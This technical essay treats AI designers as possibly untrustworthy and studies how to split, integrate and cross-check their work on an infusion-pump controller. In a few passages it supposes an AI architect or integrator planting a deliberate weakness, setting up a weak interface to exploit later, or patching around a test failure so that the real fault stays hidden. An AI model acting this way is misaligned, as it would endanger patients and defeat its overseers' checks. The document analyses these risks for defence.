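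A weakness of Yang and colleagues' method is that every agent works from a blueprint that one language model drafted. A second model, acting as judge, scores the blueprint from 1 to 10 and sends it back if the average is below 7, for up to three rounds. It checks whether the interfaces are complete, the dependencies correct and the data types consistent. This check might catch a missing time field, but it could easily miss a deliberate weakness in an otherwise tidy blueprint.

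Using **a human architect** is the most direct way to keep any AI designer from shaping the whole system, but it takes time and expertise, and the human may depend on AI more than it seems. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group report, participants described using AI tools to explore alternative architectures and document decisions. An architect who picks from three options that one AI system suggested has let that system determine the options. Participants also said that coding agents now use the decision records as memory between sessions, so an AI system that writes those records can influence every agent that later reads them. The human should at least write the list of subsystems, the permissions and the safety-related parts of each interface, and leave only the remaining detail to AI.

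**An AI architect that may not build parts.** If the architect also built the dose calculation, it could give that subsystem more access than it needs, or define an interface that hides a fault in its own work. The US government has a similar rule for contractors. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Providing systems engineering and technical direction*, a contractor that directs the engineering of a system without overall responsibility for it may not supply the system or any of its major components, or work as a subcontractor or consultant to a supplier. For major defence programmes, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Systems engineering and technical assistance contracts* requires agencies to get advice on architecture from sources independent of the programme's contractor.

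The ban removes the conflict of interest but not the architect's influence, since the missing time field would still do just as much damage. The ban also does little if the architect and one of the builders run on the same model.

**An architecture drafted by several designers.** The organisation can ask each of the four designers for a complete architecture and compare the drafts before building starts. If three drafts attach a time to each flow reading and one doesn't, the difference reveals a design choice that would have gone unnoticed in a single draft. An architecture is short compared with the finished code, so producing four drafts takes little work. Someone still has to choose one draft or merge them, and the parts of a merged architecture may fit together badly. The comparison also misses anything that all four drafts leave out. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues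 tested this arrangement.

For a device like the pump, the best choice is probably a human architect who starts from several independent drafts and makes the final decisions. If no human has time, an AI architect that works from the same drafts and is barred from building any of the parts is better than one that also builds. Either way, the organisation should test the interfaces before the designers start work.

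### Assigning subsystems across many products

Dividing a product among several designers limits each one's share of that product, but one designer can still build the same subsystem for a whole product range. If a manufacturer makes 100 pumps and always gives the alarms to D, D builds a quarter of each pump but every alarm subsystem the manufacturer sells. Any blind spot D has about alarms then affects all 100 pumps.

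The manufacturer can rotate the assignments instead. In the first pump, A builds flow sensing, B the dose calculation, C the motor drive and D the alarms. Each designer moves to the next subsystem for the next pump, and the cycle repeats every four pumps. Over 100 pumps, each designer builds each kind of subsystem 25 times. The manufacturer could also stop dividing the pumps into subsystems and give each designer 25 whole pumps. The table compares the three arrangements using the earlier probability model's assumptions.

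| | Fixed assignment | Rotation | 25 whole pumps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm subsystems that D builds | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Pumps that contain any of D's work | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Chance that all 100 alarm subsystems are bad | 5% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| Chance that at least one alarm subsystem is bad | 5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Average number of pumps affected, if one bad subsystem is enough | 18.5 | 18.5 | 5 |

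Rotation makes it very unlikely that every alarm fails in the same way, which matters to a hospital that owns many models and needs some of them to keep working. It also raises the chance that some alarms are bad. The average number of bad alarm subsystems is five in every column.

Rotation does not limit a harm that any subsystem can cause, such as a wrong dose, because D's work is still in every pump. Giving each designer whole pumps limits that harm much better across the range, but each pump is then entirely one designer's work.

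These figures assume that manufacturers design each pump's subsystems separately, which many don't. *PLACIDUS* (2024) models a family of infusion pumps in which six optional features give 36 valid configurations. If all 36 use the same alarm code, one designer has built the alarms for the whole family, whatever the assignment chart shows. Rotation would require several alarm subsystems, and the manufacturer would have to test, approve and maintain each one.

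The other drawback of rotation is lost specialisation. Ren and colleagues tested a form of rotation in which agents swapped roles after each round and left a note for the next agent. It averaged 83.3 points, level with the best of the ten ways of working, so handing over work needn't lower quality. But all the agents in a team ran the same model, so swapping roles lost no specialisation. Rotating within one project also lets every agent work on every part, which defeats the purpose of partitioning. To keep each agent to its own part of a product, designers should change places only between products.

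The same study gives some idea of how much using a specialist may help. On a photo restoration project, GLM-5.2 averaged 85.6 points and the other two models averaged 64.8 and 56.9. Rotating evenly among the three would average 69.1, more than 16 points below always using GLM-5.2. But on a tool for tracking requirements, GLM-5.2 had the lowest average, at 72.0, and DeepSeek v4 Pro had the highest, at 86.4. These scores are for whole projects, not subsystems, but gaps of that size would be a serious problem in a dose calculation.

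A manufacturer can measure how much the designers differ in skill by having each build a few trial subsystems of each kind. If they all do about equally well on one kind, rotating that work among them lowers quality only slightly. If only two are good enough, those two can alternate, so that each builds 50 of the 100. If one is much better than the rest, it may be safer to keep that specialist and tighten the permissions on its subsystem.

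Rotation also leaves the manufacturer with alarm subsystems from four different designers, which it can compare with one another as it would under duplication.

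## Joining the subsystems: failures at the boundaries

When the designers have finished, the integrator joins their subsystems into one controller. The controller can fail even if every subsystem has passed its tests, because each designer tests against its own assumptions about the neighbouring subsystems.

The earlier probability model left these faults out. The pump has five boundaries. Flow readings go to the dose calculation and to the alarms, the commanded rate goes to the motor drive and to the alarms, and the alarms can switch the drive to its slowest rate. Suppose each boundary has a 5 percent chance of a harmful mismatch, the same as each subsystem's chance of being bad. The chance of at least one fault among the four subsystems and five boundaries is then 1 − 0.95^9, or 37 percent, twice the 18.5 percent for the subsystems alone. A single designer can make such mistakes too, but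 it chooses what happens on both sides of each boundary. Testing the joined subsystems can find many of these faults.

### How sound subsystems fail together

The simplest fault is a difference in units or data format. Suppose A reports the flow in millilitres per minute and B reads the number as millilitres per hour. A true flow of 120 mL per hour arrives as 2, and B speeds up the motor to correct a shortfall that doesn't exist. Both subsystems passed their tests because each was tested in its own unit. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case from a project in which AI agents rebuilt a library for handling files. One agent's function returned file permissions as a whole number, but another agent had written tests that required text such as "755".

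Mismatched assumptions about timing or state are harder to spot because the data looks normal. If A sends a reading every five seconds and D treats three seconds of silence as a failed sensor, the alarm keeps sounding and staff may learn to ignore it. If a nurse pauses the pump for ten minutes, C stops the motor, but B is not notified. B then treats the missing fluid as a shortfall and commands a high rate as soon as the infusion resumes.

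Some duties are not assigned to any designer. After a power cut, for example, some part of the pump has to restore the prescription and decide whether to resume. If the specification gives this job to "the controller" rather than to a particular subsystem, each designer can reasonably leave it to the others.

Other faults appear only in the whole pump. A's subsystem might average its readings over 20 seconds to remove noise, and B's might correct the rate every second. Each choice is sensible alone, but together they make B's subsystem keep raising the rate after the flow has recovered and then cut it too far, so the flow swings around the prescribed rate. Testing A's subsystem alone would not reveal this, nor would testing B's with readings that respond immediately.

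### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter disappeared as it arrived at Mars on September 23, 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and operated it in flight, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and handled navigation. According to JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, one team used English units and the other metric units for a key operation. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how this happened and why nobody caught the mismatch.

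The orbiter periodically fired its thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated these pushes and wrote them to a file, which the navigators' software used to work out the trajectory. The interface specification required values in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the program wrote them in pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor.

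Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The orbiter's solar array was lopsided, so sunlight pushed on it unevenly. The engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel this effect, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The navigators aimed to pass 226 km above Mars. An hour before arrival, they calculated that the height could be as low as 110 km. The investigators later put it at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum that the orbiter could survive.

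The navigators had several chances to catch the error. For the first four months, formatting errors kept them from using the files. When they started using them in April 1999, they noticed within about a week that the data looked wrong. But most of the thrust was at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth, so they could not measure it directly. They tried to resolve the problem by email instead of using the formal reporting procedure. Meanwhile, the orbiter was doing the same calculation correctly, in metric units, and sending the results to Earth. The navigators learned of this only long after launch, and NASA found that comparing the two sets of results early might have revealed the units error.

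A correct written interface was therefore not enough. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program end to end. The navigators had joined shortly before launch and had taken no part in testing it. The investigators also listed among the contributing causes weaknesses in systems engineering, the work of making sure that a project's parts fit together.

### Two agents writing one class

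A more detailed specification should prevent some mismatches between AI designers. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) measured how much it helps on 51 tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, a unit of code that combines stored data with the functions that use it. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents wrote alternate functions and a program combined their code. All agents ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

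| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the functions' names and parameters | 55.8% | 24.6% |

More detail helped both arrangements, but two agents stayed about 30 to 35 points behind at every level of detail. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a similar gap.

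The experiment was a stress test, so these figures don't measure how often agents would fail under normal conditions. Chacón Sartori told one agent always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which look up each entry by a key. Neither could see the constructor, the code that sets up the class's stored data, so they were likely to make incompatible choices wherever the specification didn't settle how to store the data. The single agent saw the constructor and had no instruction to prefer either structure.

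A second experiment on 50 tasks separated the two handicaps. Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowered the score by 11.2 points on average. Dividing the work between two agents that could both see the constructor lowered it by 15.7 points. Doing both lowered it by 31.1 points, slightly more than the sum. Chacón Sartori calls the first effect information asymmetry and the second coordination cost, and argues from the second that the artificial habits don't cause the gap. But every pair of agents had those habits, even when both could see the constructor, so the 15.7 points include the effect of the habits. AI designers from different companies may also have different habits, though probably less extreme ones.

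In a third experiment, another agent merged the two pieces, which the first two agents had written from names and parameters alone. When the merging agent also had only the names and parameters, its classes passed 52.7 percent of the tests. With the full specification, they passed 88.9 percent, about the same as the 88.3 percent for a single agent. Adding a list of conflicts between the two pieces made no difference when the merging agent lacked the full specification, and lowered the result to 82.3 percent when the agent had the specification. An integrator therefore needs to know what the finished system must do.

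### When one agent delegates to others

Commercial coding products now let a main agent hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel. Two recent studies show what can go wrong when the main agent joins the results. In both, the aim of dividing the work was to get a better program, and the agents came from one product and usually one model family. Neither study used partitioning to limit or check a designer, so they provide evidence about failures at boundaries but not about how well partitioning protects an organisation.

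*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared one agent with a main agent that could use up to 20 subagents, on tasks that required building a complete program or library. On randomly chosen tasks in OpenAI's Codex, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a small gain on one task is weak evidence that subagents helped.

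The study's two sets of tasks show why an integrator can't judge progress from the subsystems' own tests. In one set, the tests check each module separately. After five minutes, the main agent and its subagents passed 47.2 percent of them, compared with 16.9 percent for a single agent. In the other set, the tests run the whole program, and none pass until someone writes the file that connects the modules. The main agent typically wrote that file after 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for a single agent, and the subagents gave no early lead.

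Lyu and colleagues also found a clear case of necessary work that no agent was responsible for. In a project to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua, the main agent handled the core and delegated all nine standard libraries to subagents. A single agent's program passed 76 tests that the joined program failed. Of these, 69 needed the interpreter's call stack, the record of which functions are running. Two of the libraries had to call back into it, but no agent provided the connection. The researchers ran each arrangement only once on this project.

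Li and colleagues tested three products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. With subagents, the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, and the change in the share of tasks solved ranged from a fall of 11.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.3. The researchers then read all 1,062 runs in which the products could use subagents and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them. The table lists nine of the 13 types of failure.

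| Failure | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents change the same or related files at once | 213 | A subagent replaced files that the main agent had already built |
| Work starts, ends or arrives at the wrong time | 166 | The main agent waited for subagents past its own deadline |
| Some activities use up the time needed for others | 166 | Subagents kept investigating until no time remained to finish the program |
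| Agents disturb a shared environment | 54 | Two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder |
| Nobody takes over failed work | 42 | The main agent never restarted an interrupted check |
| An agent lacks some requirements | 23 | A subagent did not learn that it had to update a list of exported functions |
| The main agent declares success too early | 18 | It compared normal output but ignored error messages |
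| Required work has no owner | 16 | Five subagents divided a library, but none received its core module |
| Agents have no agreed interface | 5 | One used numbers for file permissions and another expected text |

Limiting each designer's write access should prevent most cases of the most common failure. Missing owners and interfaces were rarer but can do more damage. For example, the library without a core module passed none of its official tests.

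These two failures may also be more common among designers from different companies. Subagents that run the same model may fill a gap in the specification with the same guess, so their work fits together by luck.

One run shows how a sensible division can still fail. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool with many separate commands for processing biological sequences. The main agent wrote the shared code, then assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents after 17.5 minutes. It assumed they could work for up to two hours and waited for all of them. Two reported finishing, and the deadline cut off the other 18, five of which had saved some code. The program built, but it lacked some commands and passed only 92 of 440 tests. The main agent never reached its planned integration and final tests.

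### Why agreements between agents fail

AI designers may produce parts that don't fit together even when they can talk to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. Two agents each added a different feature to the same program, working on separate copies and sending each other messages. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The researchers chose features that affect the same code, which a good division of work would avoid, and newer models may do better. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

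Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly improve their success. In one case, two agents agreed exactly where each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Their edits merged without conflicts, but the program failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other wrote code as if that work didn't exist. In 32 percent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. Only 26 percent were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. More conversation would probably not have helped in most of these runs, because the agents had already exchanged the necessary information or made a promise, and nothing checked the code against what they had agreed.

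### Writing the interface contract

An interface contract is the part of the specification that defines what crosses a boundary and what each side must do. It should specify units, permitted ranges, timing and what happens when something fails. The contract below covers the pump's flow readings. Its values are illustrative, and clinicians and hardware engineers would have to set them for a real pump.

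| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sender and receivers | Flow sensing (A) sends each reading to the dose calculation (B) and the alarms (D) |
| Flow rate | Millilitres per hour, to one decimal place |
| Range | 0 to 1,200. A marks any other value as invalid and does not change it to fit the range |
| Averaging | Over two seconds at most |
| Time | When the sensor took the measurement, in milliseconds on the controller's shared clock |
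| Interval | One reading per second. A reading more than three seconds old counts as missing |
| Status | Valid or invalid. B and D ignore the rate in an invalid reading |
| Missing or invalid readings | B repeats its last command for up to ten seconds. D then sounds the alarm and switches the drive to the keep-vein-open rate until staff respond |
| Start-up | B commands a rate of zero until the first valid reading arrives |
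| Owner | A named engineer, who approves every change to this contract |

This contract specifies how the pump responds to a late reading, and B and D can both see when a reading counts as too old. The paused pump needs another contract, because B cannot learn through this one that a nurse has stopped the infusion.

Software can check part of a contract. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents declare the names, inputs and results of their functions before writing them. The system then creates placeholder modules so that other agents can start work, and it rejects finished code that doesn't match the declaration. If an interface changes, agents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

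In a test with Claude Opus 4.6 on 104 library-building tasks, this check caught at least one violation in 54 percent of tasks, even though the agents had declared the interfaces themselves. Xue and colleagues estimate that teams that coordinated only by messages used 22.2 percent of their tokens on rework caused by incompatible decisions at module boundaries. A model classified the work, so the figure is approximate.

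These checks compare the form of the code and don't run it, so a number in pound-seconds would pass a check that only requires a number. Units, ranges and timing therefore need tests that run the joined code. The checks also miss some differences in form. Chacón Sartori built a similar checker, which flagged only 63 percent of the tasks that failed. It can't detect, for example, when two agents both use dictionaries but name the entries differently.

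### Giving each boundary an owner

Each boundary needs a named person who keeps the contract up to date, approves changes, makes sure the joint tests happen and investigates failures. In a small project, one engineer can own all five of the pump's boundaries. Neither designer on a boundary should own it, because an AI designer could then change the contract to fit code it has already written.

To find duties that no subsystem has been assigned, the integrator can take each requirement for the whole pump and write down which subsystem performs each step. When the line blocks, for example, A has to report the drop in flow, D has to recognise it and sound the alarm, and C has to stop pushing fluid. Under the earlier permissions, no subsystem tells C about a blockage, and D can slow the motor but not stop it. The integrator can see this gap in the list before anyone writes code. The integrator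 should do the same for start-up, pauses, power cuts and shutdown, since designers tend to concentrate on normal operation.

The integrator can also ask what each subsystem needs from the others. In the Lua project, a list of what the nine libraries needed from the core would probably have included the call stack.

### Testing the joined subsystems early

The integrator can run the first joint test before any subsystem is ready by connecting four simple stand-ins that send and receive data in the agreed form. The integrator then replaces each stand-in when the real subsystem arrives. If a test fails just after a replacement, the fault is probably in the new subsystem or at one of its boundaries. In the file-handling project, the first joint test produced nine failures, and the main agent still had time to fix the mismatches. The agent that rebuilt seqtk left its joint tests until the end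 and never ran them.

Each boundary test should cover the situations in the contract, including late, missing and invalid readings and values just inside and outside the range. Some inputs should be new every time. Lyu and colleagues found that agents often broke working programs by editing code that every input passes through. In 14 of the 15 such faults they traced in long runs with subagents, the agent tested its program after the edit but used no input that the edit had affected. In one run, the main agent added a check to the compiler it was building that wrongly rejected any text followed by a line break. Every line that imports other code ends with a line break, but all 27 of the agent's later tests used single-line programs. Single agents made the same kind of mistake, so an organisation that uses one designer needs independent test inputs too.

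At least one test should measure the system's output independently of any number the subsystems produce. For the pump, the integrator can set a rate of 100 mL per hour, run the pump into a container for an hour, and weigh the fluid. This would reveal a units error that affects the delivered rate, even if the display, the log and the sensor readings all agreed.

### Deciding which side is at fault

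When a joint test fails, each designer may give a plausible explanation that blames the other side. The integrator should therefore record everything that crosses the boundaries during testing and compare it with the contract.

- If the data breaks the contract, the sender is at fault.
- If the data meets the contract and the receiver handles it wrongly, the receiver is at fault.
- If both sides follow the contract and the pump still fails, the contract itself is wrong, and its owner has to correct it.

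By this test, the ground program was at fault in the Mars Climate Orbiter failure, because its file broke the specification. The navigators' slow response made the outcome worse but did not cause the mismatch.

The designer at fault should make the repair. Suppose A sends millilitres per minute instead of per hour, and B's designer compensates by multiplying each reading by 60. The dose is now correct, but D still receives the wrong values, and if A's designer later fixes A, B will still multiply by 60 and command a dangerously wrong rate. An AI designer that has to make a failing test pass may well choose this kind of repair, so the integrator should tell it which side of the boundary to change.

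A record of these decisions also helps when assigning later work, because it shows which designers often break contracts. But it can miss a deliberate fault. Designer A could send unusual readings that meet the contract but make B's code fail, and the rules above would blame B. The owner of the boundary should therefore look into unusual data even when the contract allows it.

### What influence the integrator gains

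The integrator's own code may be short, but twenty lines that convert B's commanded rate into the form C needs can alter every dose.

An integrator that also repairs mismatches can replace much of the designers' work. Chacón Sartori's merging agent started with two incompatible pieces and produced classes as good as a single agent's, presumably by rewriting much of what it received. If an AI integrator did this to the pump, the organisation would have used four designers but received a controller designed largely by the integrator. The integrator can also damage sound work. In one compiler run by Lyu and colleagues, the joined program failed 434 tests that a single agent's program passed. The joined program had earlier passed 138 of those tests, but began failing them while only the main agent was writing code.

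In Xue and colleagues' system, one leader agent plans the modules, assigns them and joins the results. This is convenient for building software quickly, but the leader could define a weak interface at the start and exploit it at the end. Using separate AI systems for planning and joining makes this harder but adds another system that might be bad. In the probability model, an AI architect raised the risk under partitioning to 22.6 percent, and a separate AI integrator would raise it to 1 − 0.95^6, or 26.5 percent.

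A safer arrangement gives the integrator no permission to change the subsystems. When two don't fit, the integrator reports the fault to the responsible designer. Before release, a program can compare every file in the finished controller with the version its designer delivered and report any difference. The connecting code counts as a fifth subsystem, with its own permissions and tests. If the four designers follow their contracts, this code only has to pass messages and needs no arithmetic, so a person can write it or at least read every line.

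Sending faults back takes longer than letting the integrator fix them. Close to a deadline, the quickest repair is often a small change to the connecting code, so someone other than the integrator should have to approve any such change.

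## Building the same component several times: how independent the versions are

Duplication avoids most faults at the boundaries between designers' work because each designer builds a complete component alone, but it depends on the designers making different mistakes. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how often designers make the same mistakes, first with human programmers and now with AI designers.

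### Setting up the versions

Researchers still copy the four-step procedure that Knight and Leveson (1986) used in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. An organisation could apply it to the pump's dose calculation.

1. Write one specification and try it out. Knight and Leveson rewrote theirs after an earlier project had exposed ambiguities in it. They also gave every programmer the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because harmless rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier project.
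2. Keep the designers apart. No designer sees another's work, and all questions about the specification go through one written channel. If a question reveals a flaw in the specification, every designer gets the answer.
3. Screen each version. Knight and Leveson supplied 15 worked examples for debugging, then required each program to pass 200 random test cases.
4. Run every version that passes on the same large set of inputs, and record which inputs each one gets wrong.

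Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 test cases for each program, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off involved, which is that testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. When one version fails a case, an organisation that wants a good pump rather than a measurement of independence should run that case on all the other versions, since they may contain the same fault.

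The researchers in these experiments have a reference program they trust, so they know which versions are wrong. An organisation usually doesn't have one, since an organisation with a trusted dose calculator would not need four new ones. It can only compare the versions with one another, so if they all fail in the same way on an input, the result looks like a success. To find out how often its own designers fail together, it can have them build several versions of an older component whose correct behaviour it already knows.

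If two versions fail independently on f₁ and f₂ of T inputs, they should fail together on about f₁ × f₂ / T inputs. For example, if two versions fail on 500 and 400 of a million inputs, the expected number of shared failures is 0.2, so there will probably be none. If they fail together on 300 inputs, they very probably share a fault.

### Why designers who never met fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if nobody copies anything. For each input, let θ be the proportion of all possible designers whose version would fail on it. θ therefore measures how difficult the input is. If an organisation picks two designers at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is θ². Averaged over all the inputs the component will meet, the chance is

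P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of an average version, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. Assuming independence gives only the first term, E[θ]². Since a variance is never negative, the true figure can't be lower, and it equals E[θ]² only if every input is equally difficult.

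Suppose 1 percent of the inputs to the dose calculation are hard, perhaps because the prescription changes while the line is blocked. One designer in ten gets these inputs wrong (θ = 0.1), and nobody gets any other input wrong (θ = 0). An average version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 1,000. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

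In the same example, a majority vote among three versions goes wrong when at least two of them fail. On the hard inputs, the probability of this is 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³, or 2.8 percent. Over a million inputs, a single version fails about 1,000 times and the vote about 280 times. Voting therefore helps, but an engineer who assumed that the versions fail independently would expect the vote to fail only about three times.

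Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where an average version fails on two in 10,000 inputs and a tenth of programmers fail on the hardest inputs. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen under Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also found that voting can increase the failure rate. If 60 percent of designers fail on an input, a three-way majority vote is wrong 65 percent of the time, and adding more versions raises that further.

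The earlier probability model treated a shared property as all or nothing, with a probability c that every designer has it. Modeling difficulty allows for faults that only some designers share, which comparing the versions can still reveal.

### Mixing designers who find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the designers come from one population. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to designers who work by different methods, for example in different programming languages. If the difficulty of an input is θ_A for one method and θ_B for the other, the chance that both versions fail is

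P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

When two versions are designed by different methods, the covariance between the methods' failure rates across inputs replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but can be negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose that a tenth of A-type designers fail on 1 percent of inputs, and a tenth of B-type designers fail on a different 1 percent. Each version fails on an average of one input in 1,000, but an A-type and a B-type version never fail together, whereas independent versions sometimes would.

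Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, looked for such differences between people and AI models. They took programs that people had submitted years earlier to a programming contest site and had 14 models write programs for the same three problems. They counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed on the same test.

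In one of the problems, Factovisors, a program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. When single programs failed on average once in 100,000 tests, two human-written programs failed together 212 times less often than one program failed alone. The improvement was 119 times for two AI-written programs and 407 times for one of each. Even the mixed pairs fell far short of the 100,000-fold improvement that independent failures would have given.

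On another problem, the programs in some mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, which requires a negative covariance. Almeida and colleagues call their most extreme figure deceptive, because the AI programs in those pairs were so unreliable that the pairs' reliability came almost entirely from the human program. Still, their results suggest that an organisation may gain more by having an engineer write one version of the dose calculation than by adding another AI designer. The human programs date from before AI coding tools, though, and an engineer who relies heavily on an AI assistant may bring back the faults that the second version was supposed to avoid.

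### Twenty-seven students and a missile interceptor

Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment designed to test independence directly. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and produces 241 yes-or-no results. The students spent an average of about 48 hours each. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and counted any wrong result as a failure.

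Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repetition. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

In the preliminary analysis, every fault shared between programs involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same bad habits from one teacher. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the program had to use. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle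 between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times because the surrounding code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggested that these faults arose because some parts of a problem are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. They did not blame the specification. Experience did not reliably prevent shared faults either. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with other programs.

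The experiment used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. The result showed that an N-version system may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence, but Knight and Leveson stressed that this did not make N-version programming useless.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI designers. They combined 23 models, running in five coding products, with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), and had each of the 69 combinations write one program from the original specification. Forty-eight passed the 200-case screen. Among the 21 that failed, 12 never delivered the required program, five crashed at once, and four gave wrong answers.

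In tests on a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. There were 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once. In 121 of these, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs combined versions from different coding products. Changing the programming language did not remove the overlap either.

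The main cause was one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them may be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that uses the circumcircle would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

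Versions in all three languages and from several vendors made mistakes on these two conditions. Codex was the exception, with all 11 of its admitted versions processing the million inputs without a failure.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits a less common fault, in which two ways of measuring an angle gave different answers when the program had to round. It fits the circle mistake less well, because the requirement that points fit inside a circle is clear enough. The designers seem to have used a familiar formula that was wrong for this task. Rewriting the specification might not prevent this mistake, but adding a worked example with three points nearly in a line probably would.

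The table compares the two experiments. The students' two averages and the last row are calculated from the published counts. The last row gives the failures of a vote if versions failed independently, and treats a vote as failing whenever at least two of its three versions fail.

| Over a million inputs | 27 student versions (1986) | 48 agent versions (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
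| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a three-way vote | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

The agents' versions were individually more reliable than the students', but voting improved them much less. Voting cut failures by a factor of 19 for the students and three for the agents. The students made many different mistakes, most of which a vote can correct. The agents made fewer mistakes, but a large group of agents made the same one. Ron and colleagues used only one problem and generated only one version per combination, so another run or specification could give a different factor.

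### What a vote gets wrong and a comparison can still catch

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 versions and took a majority vote in each. The vote never failed in 11,844 groups and failed at least once in the other 5,452.

The published totals are enough to work out roughly what happened in those groups, though anyone relying on this calculation should check it against the researchers' public data. Suppose that 18 versions share the circle mistake and all fail on the same 419 inputs, while two other versions share a fault that affects 10 inputs. The vote then fails in 5,406 groups because of the circle mistake and in 46 because of the other fault. The total of 5,452 groups and the average of 130.99 failures both match the published figures.

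On this reconstruction, the groups divide as follows on the 419 inputs, assuming that the circle mistake always leads to the same wrong output.

| Versions in the group with the circle mistake | Number of groups | Result on the 419 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,060 | All three are right |
| One | 7,830 | The vote is right and one version disagrees |
| Two | 4,590 | The vote is wrong and one version disagrees |
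| Three | 816 | The vote is wrong and nobody disagrees |

Voting gave little protection against the shared mistake. A version picked at random has a 37.5 percent chance of containing it, and a three-way vote has a 31 percent chance of giving the wrong answer because of it. If more than half of the versions had made the mistake, voting would have made a wrong answer more likely, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Failures fell from 387 to 131 mostly because two better versions could nearly always outvote one very poor version, which failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others put together.

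Comparing the versions' answers works much better than counting votes. Only 816 groups, fewer than 5 percent, consist entirely of versions with the circle mistake. In the other 4,636 groups whose vote fails, one version gives a different answer. Checking for disagreement would therefore expose the problem in 85 percent of the groups that a vote gets wrong. A voting program that passes on only the majority's answer loses this warning. The organisation should record every disagreement, even though working out which version is right takes further effort.

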